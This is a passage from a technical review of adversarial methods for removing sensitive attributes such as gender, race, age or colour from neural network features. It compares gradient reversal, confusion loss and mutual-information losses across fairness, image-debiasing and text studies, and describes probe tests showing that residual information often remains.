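Edwards and Storkey aimed at demographic parity, which can be the wrong criterion when the groups' true rates differ. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that the same architecture could meet another criterion if the adversary trained on different examples. The adversary receives the features through a gradient reversal layer. If it trains on people with all labels, successful training makes the features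 independent of the sensitive attribute, which leads to parity. When it trains only on people who earn more than $50,000, the features have to be independent of gender only among those people. This leads to *equality of opportunity*, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups.

The argument for parity holds only if the adversary's examples contain high and low earners in their true proportions within each group. If the sample instead held equal numbers of high- and low-earning men and women, features that predicted income perfectly would contain no information about gender in that sample. The adversary would fail to predict gender, yet the income predictions would still favour men in the real population.

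Without an adversary, the network's accuracy on Adult was 82.3%. Its rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by 19.1 percentage points, and its rate of correct predictions differed by 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 among high earners. In line with the theory, training the adversary on either high or low earners helped most with the gap in that same group. Using equal numbers of men and women improved fairness more, and more steadily, than using a random sample, but it also reduced accuracy more.

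Gender labels for as few as 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, usually had a clear effect. This matters because organizations often lack data on protected attributes. The network also does not need a person's gender to make a prediction.

### An adversary that receives only the prediction

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, moved the adversary from the features to the network's output. For demographic parity, the adversary tries to recover the protected attribute from the prediction alone. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label. If the label is income and the attribute is gender, the adversary can learn from the label how the two are related, so the prediction helps it only by revealing something about gender that the label doesn't. Training the network against the adversary removes this extra information from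 the prediction.

They also changed the update. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves against

g − proj(g onto h) − αh

The last term is the reversed gradient. The middle term removes the part of g that lies along h, because a step that improves the task can also help the adversary. Suppose g = (2, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the combined gradient is (1.5, 2). A small step against it lowers the adversary's loss by 1.5 times the step size, making the attribute easier to recover. Subtracting the projection, (2, 0), changes the combined gradient to (−0.5, 2). The adversary's loss now rises by 0.5 times the step size. The task loss still falls, but by 3 times the step size instead of 7.

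The method was hard to train. At first, the models often ended up closer to parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they raised α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. Their proof that the method reaches the chosen criterion relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that, as they acknowledge, most neural networks do not satisfy.

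On Adult, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression for equalized odds. The table gives its results on the test set. The last two rows are calculated from the counts of right and wrong predictions they published.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to be high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to be low earners | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
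| All people predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| All predictions that were wrong | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |

The error rates in the first two rows became nearly equal, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the model became almost no better at identifying high-earning women. The gap among high earners closed because the model missed more high-earning men, and the gap among low earners closed partly because it misclassified more low-earning women. A parity gap of 10 percentage points remained, which equalized odds permits because 30.0% of the men and 10.9% of the women in the test set were high earners.

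A constructed example in the same paper shows why it can help to give the network the protected attribute. One input, r, is the protected attribute, either 0 or 1. The other, u, is a useful measurement that is on average 1 higher when r = 1. Ordinary training gave the prediction σ(0.7u + 0.7r), which favours the group with r = 1 through both inputs. Adversarial training for parity gave σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), where the negative weight on r cancels the average group difference in u. The network could not have cancelled it so exactly without access to r.

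### Features that other people will reuse

An adversary on the output protects one prediction. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, considered an organization that passes features to other companies, which may train any classifier they like on them. They therefore put the adversary back on the features and changed its loss. For demographic parity, the adversary maximizes

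score = 1 − (its average error on group 0) − (its average error on group 1)

For yes-or-no answers, this score equals the share of group 1 that the adversary assigns to group 1, minus the share of group 0 that it assigns to group 1. The proof resembles Edwards and Storkey's. An adversary could copy the task head's answers, or reverse them, and its score would equal the task head's parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high, so its score is an upper bound on the gap. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and the score averages errors separately within each of the four combinations of group and label.

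Averaging by group matters when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of people belong to group 0, an adversary that always predicts "group 0" is 90% accurate but scores 0. An adversary that correctly classifies 70% of each group is less accurate overall but scores 0.4 because it has found a difference between the groups. Cross-entropy is less crude than accuracy, but Madras and colleagues constructed an unbalanced dataset where it also misguides the adversary. This agrees with Beutel and colleagues' finding that balanced groups work better.

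On Adult, the loss designed for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the permitted gap was small. This advantage was inconsistent elsewhere, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Their most informative test used health records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder for equalized odds with respect to a measure of the patient's risk of death, then froze it and trained classifiers with no fairness term to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. They measured unfairness as the difference in false positive rates between the age groups plus the difference in false negative rates. Averaged over the ten tasks, unfairness was 0.26 for networks trained directly on the records, 0.25 when the encoder was trained against an adversary that received the output, and 0.16 when the adversary received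 the features. Training against the features was the fairest method on seven of the ten tasks.

So an adversary on the features seems clearly better when the later tasks are unknown. However, it did not remove all information about age. A new network could predict the age group from the features with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always choosing the larger group and 78.7% for features trained without a fairness term. Some remaining information is expected, because equalized odds allows the features to keep any information about age that the risk label contains.

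### Prices and treatments

Recent work often combines an adversary with a direct penalty on unequal decisions. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian et al., 2025) trains a graph neural network to set a price for each member of a social network. The model computes each person's features partly from those of their friends, so friendship patterns can reveal gender even when gender is not an input. An adversary tries to predict gender from the features, and a second loss term penalizes the difference between the average prices for men and women.

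The friendships came from Pokec, a Slovak social network, while the customers' willingness to pay was simulated. On one part of the network, the average price gap was 5.80 with neither fairness term, 3.41 with the adversary alone, 0.34 with the penalty alone and 0.16 with both. Average profit per customer stayed between 10.81 and 11.08. On another part, the four gaps were 1.65, 1.03, 0.25 and 0.14. The penalty reduced the gap far more than the adversary did, which is unsurprising because it directly targets the quantity that the researchers measured. Madras and colleagues had already noted that an ideal adversary with access only to the outputs and labels amounts to adding the fairness gap to the loss. For a single known decision, the simpler penalty looks like the better starting point, with the adversary as a supplement.

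Three of the same researchers used a similar design to choose among treatments in *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026). One of their datasets covers 64,000 customers whom a retailer had randomly assigned to one of three marketing strategies. They aimed to choose the strategy most likely to bring each customer to the website, without letting the choice depend on whether the customer had bought women's merchandise in the past year. They measured unfairness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both groups receive each strategy equally often.

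One standard method scored 0.498, and withholding the attribute from its inputs reduced this only to 0.478. An adversary on the hidden features and a penalty on the covariance between the attribute and the outputs together reduced the score to 0.048. The estimated share of customers visiting the website hardly changed, at 18.3% compared with 18.4%. Increasing the covariance penalty made the choices steadily fairer. Increasing the adversary's weight helped only up to 0.05, after which fairness generally got worse, possibly because training became less stable.

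## Unlearning a known bias in faces and coloured digits

Researchers used adversaries on census and hospital records to make decisions fairer, which usually lowered accuracy slightly. In 2018, two groups working on images used them to improve accuracy instead. They built training sets in which an unwanted attribute predicted the label almost perfectly, then tested the networks on images without that correlation. Both groups assumed that developers know the bias in advance and either have some images labelled for it or can compute those labels with software.

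### The confusion loss

Actresses in the film database IMDb tend to be younger than actors. A network trained to estimate age from their photographs can therefore improve its score by predicting lower ages for women. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) tried to prevent this by attaching a gender classifier to the network's features and training the encoder to make that classifier's output uninformative.

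A gradient reversal layer pushes the encoder to make the gender classifier wrong, but a classifier that is always wrong still reveals gender. Alvi and colleagues instead used a *confusion loss*, which they took from work on domain adaptation. If the classifier gives the K possible attribute values the probabilities q₁ to q_K, the loss is

C = −(1/K) Σ log qₖ

This is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the classifier's output, and it is lowest when every qₖ equals 1/K. With natural logarithms, a classifier that gives one gender 0.99 and the other 0.01 has a confusion loss of 2.31. At 0.5 each, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69. The formula does not include the true gender, so the encoder cannot minimise the loss by making the classifier confidently wrong.

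Lowering the confusion loss makes the classifier worse at its own job, so Alvi and colleagues alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and train the bias classifier until its loss stops falling.
2. Hold the bias classifier fixed and update the encoder and task head to reduce Lₜ + αC, where Lₜ is the task loss and α is 0.1.

Equal probabilities are a sensible target only if the attribute values are equally common. If 80% of the photographs showed men, a classifier that learned nothing from the features would give "man" a probability of 0.8. Alvi and colleagues therefore weighted each example's loss by the inverse of its class's frequency, so that such a classifier would output equal probabilities.

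The method can also remove several attributes at once. It uses one classifier for each attribute and averages their confusion losses in the second step. The labels can come from different datasets, so no photograph needs a label for every attribute. Alvi and colleagues took age and gender from IMDb and head pose from another face collection. For ancestral origin, they gathered 14,000 photographs through web searches and sorted them by hand into four regions.

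### Faces with a planted bias

IMDb's labels are unreliable because a picture on an actor's profile may show a co-star. Alvi and colleagues kept only photographs whose labels roughly agreed with the estimates of a commercial face-analysis service. This cut the dataset from 150,000 images to 60,000. A gender classifier's test accuracy was 75% on the original images and 99% on the cleaned ones. For the unlearning experiments, they started from a network already trained to recognise faces and left its convolutional layers unchanged.

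They first trained an age classifier on the cleaned photographs, which kept their natural bias, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women of each age. Without unlearning, the network tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. Unlearning gender lowered the divergence between the predicted age distributions for men and women from 0.049 to 0.027, while accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%. The network relied less on gender, but more than half of the divergence remained.

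The stronger test used two training sets in which age predicted gender. One contained only women up to 30 and men over 40, and the other contained only older women and younger men. The networks had to recognise gender while unlearning age. Unlearning raised accuracy on the gender-balanced test set from 70% to 86% for the first training set and from 62% to 82% for the second. Ordinary networks had often classified older women as men after training on the first set, and younger women as men after training on the second.

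In a third experiment, each of the four attributes was the task in turn, and the other three were unwanted. When the task was gender, accuracy stayed at 99%, while a classifier's accuracy for ancestral origin fell from 85% to 26%, against a chance level of 25%. In nine of the twelve combinations of task and unwanted attribute, accuracy on the unwanted attribute ended within five percentage points of chance. The worst result was for the network that recognised pose, from which a classifier could still identify origin 39% of the time, down from 88%. Task accuracy fell only for age, from 79% to 74%.

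### From mutual information to a minimax loss

Three months later, Kim and colleagues arrived at a similar method by a different route. They started from the penalty on mutual information that the first section introduced:

minimize Lₜ + λ I(Z;A) over the encoder and task head

The training data fix H(A), so minimizing the mutual information means maximizing H(A|Z). H(A|Z) depends on P(A|Z), the true probability of each colour given the features, which is intractable.

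Kim and colleagues therefore introduced an *auxiliary distribution*, Q(A|Z), which is an estimate of P(A|Z) that a network can compute. If Q equals P exactly, then

−H(A|Z) = average of Σₐ Q(a|z) log Q(a|z)

and the encoder can minimize the right-hand side directly. The condition that Q equals P will not hold early in training, so they replaced it with a penalty, μ D(P‖Q). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

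The penalty still contains the unknown P, but there is a way around this. Suppose a bias head computes Q, and Lₐ is its average cross-entropy on the true colour labels. With unlimited data,

Lₐ = H(A|Z) + D(P‖Q)

The first term does not depend on the bias head's weights, so training the head as an ordinary colour classifier also brings Q closer to P, even without knowing P.

So far, nothing in the derivation sets the encoder against the bias head. In their supplementary derivation, Kim and colleagues add μLₐ to the loss with a plus sign. In the final objective, however, they reverse the sign for the encoder, because they expected it to help if the features also made colour hard to predict:

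min over θₑ, θₜ and max over θₐ of: Lₜ + λ Σₐ Q(a|z) log Q(a|z) − μLₐ

where the whole expression is an average over the training images. The last term is the familiar adversarial one, and Kim and colleagues implement it with a gradient reversal layer. The new part is the entropy term in the middle. Read literally, the formula also trains the bias head to make this term large, which would make its output more confident. In practice, Kim and colleagues hold the head fixed for that term and train it only to predict colour.

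### Two losses with the same target

The entropy term and the confusion loss look different but have the same minimum. Write q for the bias head's output, u for equal probabilities over K values, and N for the entropy term Σ qₖ log qₖ. Then

N = D(q‖u) − log K

C = D(u‖q) + log K

Both losses measure the divergence between the head's output and equal probabilities, but in opposite directions. Both are lowest when q = u, but they differ in how strongly they push the encoder. For an attribute with two values, the table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the head's score for the true value when the head gives that value probability q. A negative number means the loss pushes the score up.

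| q | Gradient reversal: 1 − q | Entropy term: q(1 − q) log(q/(1 − q)) | Confusion loss: q − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Gradient reversal keeps pushing the encoder after the head has reached chance, and pushes harder as the head becomes more wrong. The other two losses stop pushing at chance, and if the head falls below chance, they push it back up. When the head is almost certain of the right answer, only the confusion loss gives the encoder a strong signal.

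In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues object that adversarial methods cannot train the bias classifier to convergence before each encoder update, because the gradients would become too small. The classifier is therefore always somewhat out of date and estimates the mutual information poorly. They direct this objection at both Alvi's and Kim's methods, but it seems much weaker against the confusion loss that Alvi and colleagues use, whose gradient at the classifier's output stays large. Alvi and colleagues' procedure also trains the classifier to convergence in every round.

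### Digits in ten colours

To test the method, Kim and colleagues made the dataset now known as Colored MNIST. They gave each digit a mean colour: crimson for 0, teal for 1, lemon for 2, bondi blue for 3, orange for 4, violet for 5, cyan for 6, pink for 7, lime for 8 and maroon for 9. For each training image, they drew red, green and blue values from normal distributions around the mean colour of its class, on a scale from 0 to 1, and redrew any value that fell outside the scale.

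A smaller variance in these distributions strengthens the bias, because colour then predicts the digit more reliably. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each variance from 0.02 to 0.05, in steps of 0.005. For each test image, they picked one of the ten mean colours at random and added the same amount of variation, so colour carried no information about the digit.

Ragonesi and colleagues describe the seven values as standard deviations, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the dataset. The average colours listed in Kim and colleagues' supplement fit a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14 (36 on a scale from 0 to 255).

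With this much variation, the colours of some classes overlap. Teal is (0, 128, 128) and bondi blue is (0, 149, 182). A classifier that separated ones from threes by colour alone would misclassify about 21% of them at a variance of 0.02 and about 31% at 0.05. (This calculation ignores the redrawing of values outside the scale.) Using shape as well would improve its accuracy even on the training set, which would not be the case if every zero were exactly the same red, and so on for the other digits. Kim and colleagues did not test variances below 0.02, where the overlap disappears, but Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) later did in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*.

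Other datasets with similar names work differently. Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto used Biased MNIST in *EnD*. It colours the background instead of the digit and gives between 99% and 99.9% of the training images the colour assigned to their class, so accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable.

The bias head also needs colour labels, which Kim and colleagues computed from the pixels. They shrank each image by a factor of 4 and divided the range of each colour channel into eight equal levels. The bias head, which has two convolutional layers, thus learns to predict a coarse version of the image's colours. No one has to label the colours by hand, which is also convenient for street scenes.

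Kim and colleagues published their digit results only as a plot, but later papers give the numbers. The first three columns of results in the table of test accuracies below come from Ragonesi and colleagues, who ran the baseline themselves and took the other two methods' results from earlier work. The last column comes from *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020), in which Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues independently reran Kim and colleagues' method.

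| Colour variance | Baseline | Confusion loss | Kim and colleagues | Kim's method, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 47.6% | 67.6% | 81.8% | 64.5% |
| 0.025 | 54.2% | 71.3% | 88.2% | 72.0% |
| 0.030 | 66.4% | 79.4% | 91.1% | 78.7% |
| 0.035 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 82.7% |
| 0.040 | 78.5% | 86.8% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| 0.045 | 83.8% | 89.0% | 95.4% | 88.2% |
| 0.050 | 87.0% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 90.0% |

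Unlearning colour helped at every variance, and it helped most where the bias was strongest. But the size of the gain is uncertain. At a variance of 0.02, the original result is 34 percentage points above the baseline, while the rerun is only 17 points above it.

Grari and colleagues attribute the difference to their encoding of colour as three continuous values instead of the 24 bits that Ragonesi and colleagues had used. Their theoretical analysis suggests why this could matter. An adversary that predicts a continuous value by minimizing squared error learns only the average of that value for given features. Suppose the red level is 0 or 1 equally often in one group of digits and always 0.5 in another. Both groups average 0.5, so this adversary cannot tell them apart, although a classifier that predicts discrete levels could.

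The choice of settings may also have contributed. Grari and colleagues chose each method's settings by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking accuracy on the rest. If both parts came from the coloured training set, a network that relied on colour would have scored well on the check. Ragonesi and colleagues point out this problem and propose instead choosing the largest λ at which the network still fits the training data and the estimated mutual information falls.

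Their own method replaces the bias head with a network that estimates mutual information by comparing real pairs of features and colours with shuffled pairs. They trained this estimator for 80 steps before each encoder update and reached 86.4% at a variance of 0.02, compared with 81.8% for Kim and colleagues' method. Grari and colleagues reran both methods and got the opposite order, with 59.2% for the estimator and 64.5% for Kim's method. Because the ranking changes with the colour encoding and the settings, these results are weak evidence that either method is better.

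Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report the best result at that variance among these papers, 94.3%, in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*. They also used an estimator of mutual information, but compared each image's features with colour information from other images of similar colour. They reasoned that features may no longer match the exact red of one zero but still be related to the pinks and rubies of others.

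### What the greyscale comparison measures

Kim and colleagues also trained and tested a network on greyscale versions of the coloured digits. Their method performed about as well as this network, and slightly better at most variances. They took this as evidence that unlearning had removed the colour bias and produced more informative features.

The comparison is a weaker test than it appears, because converting an image to grey keeps differences in brightness. With the standard conversion weights, the maroon nines' mean colour becomes a grey level of 38 out of 255 and the lemon twos' becomes 214. A network can therefore still use brightness to predict the digit, and the accuracies suggest that the greyscale network did. If Kim and colleagues' 81.8% at a variance of 0.02 was close to the greyscale result, the greyscale network also scored far below the 99% or so that networks normally reach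 on MNIST. Matching the greyscale network is a large improvement over the baseline, but it doesn't show that the bias was gone.

Kim and colleagues checked this more directly by recolouring all the test digits with a single mean colour. The ordinary network then gave many different digits the same label. Its mistakes for teal and bondi blue were similar, as one would expect if it relied on colour. After unlearning, they no longer saw this pattern.

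Their method was less successful on a version of MNIST with several biases at once, where it did not improve on the baseline in *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021). The biases it was set to remove affected it about as much as the hidden ones.

### Dogs, cats and the colour of fur

For a test on real photographs, Kim and colleagues used 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats from a public competition. They sorted the animals by hand into bright, dark and other, and made two training sets, one with 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats and the other with 6,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats. A network trained on either set can be tested on the other, where the link between colour and animal is reversed.

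Kim and colleagues also used the competition's 12,500 test images. The organisers had not published labels for these, so the team used the predictions of a network trained on all 25,000 pictures as labels. All the networks were versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and began with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | Bright dogs and dark cats: opposite set | Same training: test set | Dark dogs and bright cats: opposite set | Same training: test set |
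|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| Greyscale images | 83.7% | 94.8% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| Confusion loss | 85.3% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 90.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 83.6% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 90.1% |
| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 89.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 92.9% |
| Kim's loss without the reversal layer | 88.5% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Kim's full method | 90.3% | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.8% |

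Gradient reversal alone accounts for more than half of the improvement on the opposite set, raising accuracy from 75.0% to 83.6% in the first case. Adding the entropy term brings it to 90.3%, and adding the confusion loss instead brings it to 89.4%. The similar results are not surprising, since both losses push the bias head towards equal probabilities. Combining gradient reversal with either loss seems to matter much more than which loss is used. Kim and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so a difference of about one point may be due to chance.

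Converting the images to greyscale could not remove the bias because Kim and colleagues had sorted the animals by brightness, which remains in a grey picture. An adversary that predicts colour levels can also act on brightness.

### Smaller gains on faces

Kim and colleagues then used the IMDb photographs, which they cleaned with their own procedure and split almost as Alvi and colleagues had. One training set had 36,004 images of women under 30 and men aged 40 or over. The other had 16,800 images of older women and younger men. The test set had 13,129 images from the same two age ranges, without a planted link between age and gender.

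| Task and method | Young women and older men: opposite set | Same training: test set | Older women and young men: opposite set | Same training: test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, baseline | 59.9% | 84.4% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Gender, confusion loss | 63.7% | 85.6% | 57.3% | 69.9% |
| Gender, Kim's method | 68.0% | 86.7% | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| Age, baseline | 54.3% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| Age, confusion loss | 66.8% | 75.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
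| Age, Kim's method | 65.3% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

For gender, Kim's method was best throughout, but its best result on an opposite set was only 68.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. For age, the confusion loss did slightly better on the opposite sets. On the ordinary test set, unlearning gender barely helped the age classifier.

Kim and colleagues explain the smaller gains by how the two attributes are related. Colour is unrelated to which digit an image shows, so the digit classifier loses no useful information when colour is removed. Age and gender are not fully independent in faces (a beard, for example, is a sign of both), so removing information about one can also remove information that helps to recognise the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that people should understand a bias well before they remove it.

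This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. In the dog and cat sets, as in the face sets, the unwanted attribute completely determines the label, so removing all information about the attribute would also have removed the information about the label, even if the two are independent outside these datasets. The methods can only have worked because removal was incomplete or because the encoder could use information from a source other than the biased images.

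Pretraining is one such source. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, so the animal network started with features for their shapes, but ImageNet has no categories for age or gender. Alvi and colleagues, whose network had already learned to recognise faces, reported gains of 16 and 20 points with the confusion loss. When Kim and colleagues reimplemented the loss, they found gains of about one point or less on the test set. The two groups used different networks and test images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

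The baseline is uncertain too. When Ragonesi and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the full face sets, it performed considerably better than Kim and colleagues' published baseline. They had to limit training to 2,000 images to get similar figures. They used a larger network, ResNet-50, which may account for some of the difference, but part of the published improvement may still reflect a weak baseline.

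A later result suggests that the correlation between age and gender was not what limited Kim's method on the age task. Tartaglione and colleagues penalised the similarity of features instead of using an adversary. After training on older women and young men, their network classified age correctly for 74.3% of the opposite set and 78.8% of the test set, compared with 62.2% and 63.0% for Kim's method. Since the images had the same correlation, much more of the useful information was recoverable than Kim's method kept.

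Results outside these face sets with planted bias are also modest. Zhu and colleagues applied Kim's method to a smartphone test for Parkinson's disease in which people tap the screen with two fingers. Age is strongly related to the diagnosis, and unlearning it raised the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.759. On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports 86.55% accuracy for Madras and colleagues' adversarial method and 86.57% for ordinary training. The accuracy gap between groups was 6.9 points with the adversary and 6.8 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

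## Testing whether the information is gone

The experiments on digits and faces mostly measured accuracy on the main task. A network that classifies red sevens correctly cannot depend much on colour, but its features may still encode it. The adversary's accuracy during training is more direct evidence, but the attribute may remain in the features even after that accuracy falls to chance.

However, an adversary can fail to predict the attribute even when the features still contain it. The adversary may be too small to detect how the features encode the attribute, or it may have trained badly. It also has to learn from an encoder that changes at every step. In the earlier example, the encoder reached z = −c before the adversary could adapt. A new classifier trained after the encoder stops changing has time to learn how the features encode the attribute.

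### A test with new classifiers

A proper test therefore starts after training has finished:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the features of a set of examples.
2. Train new probes to predict the attribute from those features. Begin with a linear classifier, then try deeper networks and other kinds of classifier, restarting each from several sets of initial weights.
3. Measure their accuracy on examples that played no part in training the probes or, ideally, the encoder. If the data are about people, nobody should appear in both sets, because a probe might otherwise learn to recognise individuals.
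4. Compare the best probe with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, and with the best probe on a network trained without an adversary.

Like the adversary's loss, a probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on mutual information. If an attribute has two equally common values and a probe's error rate is e, then

I(Z;A) ≥ 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An accuracy of 56% implies at least 0.01 bits of information about the attribute, and 64.5% implies at least 0.06 bits. These are averages, so they can hide cases where the attribute is fully recoverable. A probe would also reach 56% if it could identify the attribute with certainty in 12% of cases and guessed in the rest. And if a probe or an adversary fails to find the information, it may still be there.

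### Tweets that still revealed their authors

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this kind of test on Twitter messages. For race, they used 59.2 million tweets labeled by a model that uses the author's location and words. They kept tweets labeled with more than 80% confidence and used two dialect categories as proxies for Black and white authors. For gender and age (18–34, or 35 and over), they used up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people whose details annotators had looked up.

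The network predicted either whether an emoji removed from the tweet was positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and another 10,000 for evaluation, with tasks and attributes balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word, and the adversary had one hidden layer behind a gradient reversal layer. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets.

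| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Probe, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Probe, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.5% | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 71.5% | 81.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 60.1% | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was within four percentage points of chance in every case. In the first row it was 49.0%, but the new probe reached 56.0%. With 10,000 tweets, sampling error is about half a point, which is too small to explain the gap. The adversary removed some information, but for gender it reduced a probe's advantage over guessing by only 1.6 points, from 10.1 to 8.5.

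The two classifiers had the same design and data, so the adversary's size can't explain the difference. It probably arose because the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained, although two natural remedies, restarting the adversary periodically and giving it several rounds of training alone, did not improve the results. Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the possibility that the encoder had only memorised how to hide the attribute in its training tweets. New probes reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy on held-out parts of that data. On 166,000 tweets that the network had never processed, a probe identified race with 59.7% accuracy.

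They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The next table gives the range of probe accuracies for each approach. An accuracy below 50% is counted as equally far above it. For example, 40% is counted as 60%, because reversing the probe's answers would make it right 60% of the time. The race column is for the sentiment task, and the other two columns are for the mention task.

| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
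|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 56.2–58.1% | 55.4–58.9% | 54.3–60.2% |
| λ from 1.5 to 5 | 57.3–60.2% | 54.9–57.2% | 53.2–58.5% |
| Two, three or five adversaries | 54.8–57.4% | 54.1–56.4% | 55.7–58.8% |

Larger adversaries and larger adversarial weights (λ) sometimes helped with gender and age but never with race. One large adversary even made age easier to recover than it was without an adversary. At λ = 5, accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at 50%. Using five adversaries with different initial weights helped most consistently, but with ten the model could not learn the main task.

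Elazar and Goldberg also made race predict sentiment in the training data, with an 80:20 racial split in one sentiment class and the reverse in the other. They trained and tested the probe on balanced data so that it could not score well by predicting sentiment. The probe predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Every larger adversary left more information about race than the standard one.

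Some tweets revealed much more than others. In ten repetitions of the balanced race experiment, at least nine probes agreed on 946 tweets and were right about 776 of them. Such tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updates rare words too seldom to remove what they reveal.

Researchers do not always run this test. Elazar and Goldberg point to earlier work on private text features that reported only the adversary's accuracy, and the street-scene study discussed later also lacks a new probe.

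### Would the probes work on other people's tweets?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned the results for gender and age. They trained probes on the original collection and tested them on other data. On tweets by held-out authors from the same collection, the probes still identified gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%. For gender, accuracy fell to 52.6% on tweets by 100 newly chosen authors, 50.7% on another Twitter dataset, and chance level on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. For age, it was 55.1% on blogs but at or barely above chance on the other new datasets.

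Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns peculiar to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people. This is a good reason to test on new people, but the conclusion is too strong. The signs of age may differ between hotel reviews and tweets, and a probe trained on reviews might find them. They also did not retest race, which probes had been able to predict from unseen tweets. Their results don't show how well the adversary worked either, because the probes for the untreated network transferred just as poorly. Those probes' accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 50% or 51% elsewhere.

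### Faces, scenes and medical records

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same problem in images and other data. They call it overlearning when a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes the task does not require. They trained networks with and without an adversary, then trained probes of the same architecture as the adversary on the final hidden layer.

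| Task | Attribute | Guessing | Probe, no adversary | Probe, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4%, 90.2% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 98.8%, 97.9% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4%, 90.8% |
| Risk of death from health records | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 84.3%, 80.2% |
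| Author's age from a tweet | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2%, 58.0% |
| Score from a review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 57.8%, 56.8% |

The adversary removed more than half of the excess accuracy for scene types but almost none for age in the health records. In 2017, Xie and colleagues reported much better results for adversarial training. Song and Shmatikov point out that Xie's team tested it with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary itself.

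Giving the adversary more weight did not solve the problem. For face identity and tweet authorship, it damaged the main task while the probe's accuracy fell slightly or not at all. For race and review authorship, the probe became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may overpower the rest of training, so that "censoring defeats itself". This is plausible because an encoder can make the adversary predict incorrectly by recording the attribute in a new form instead of discarding it.

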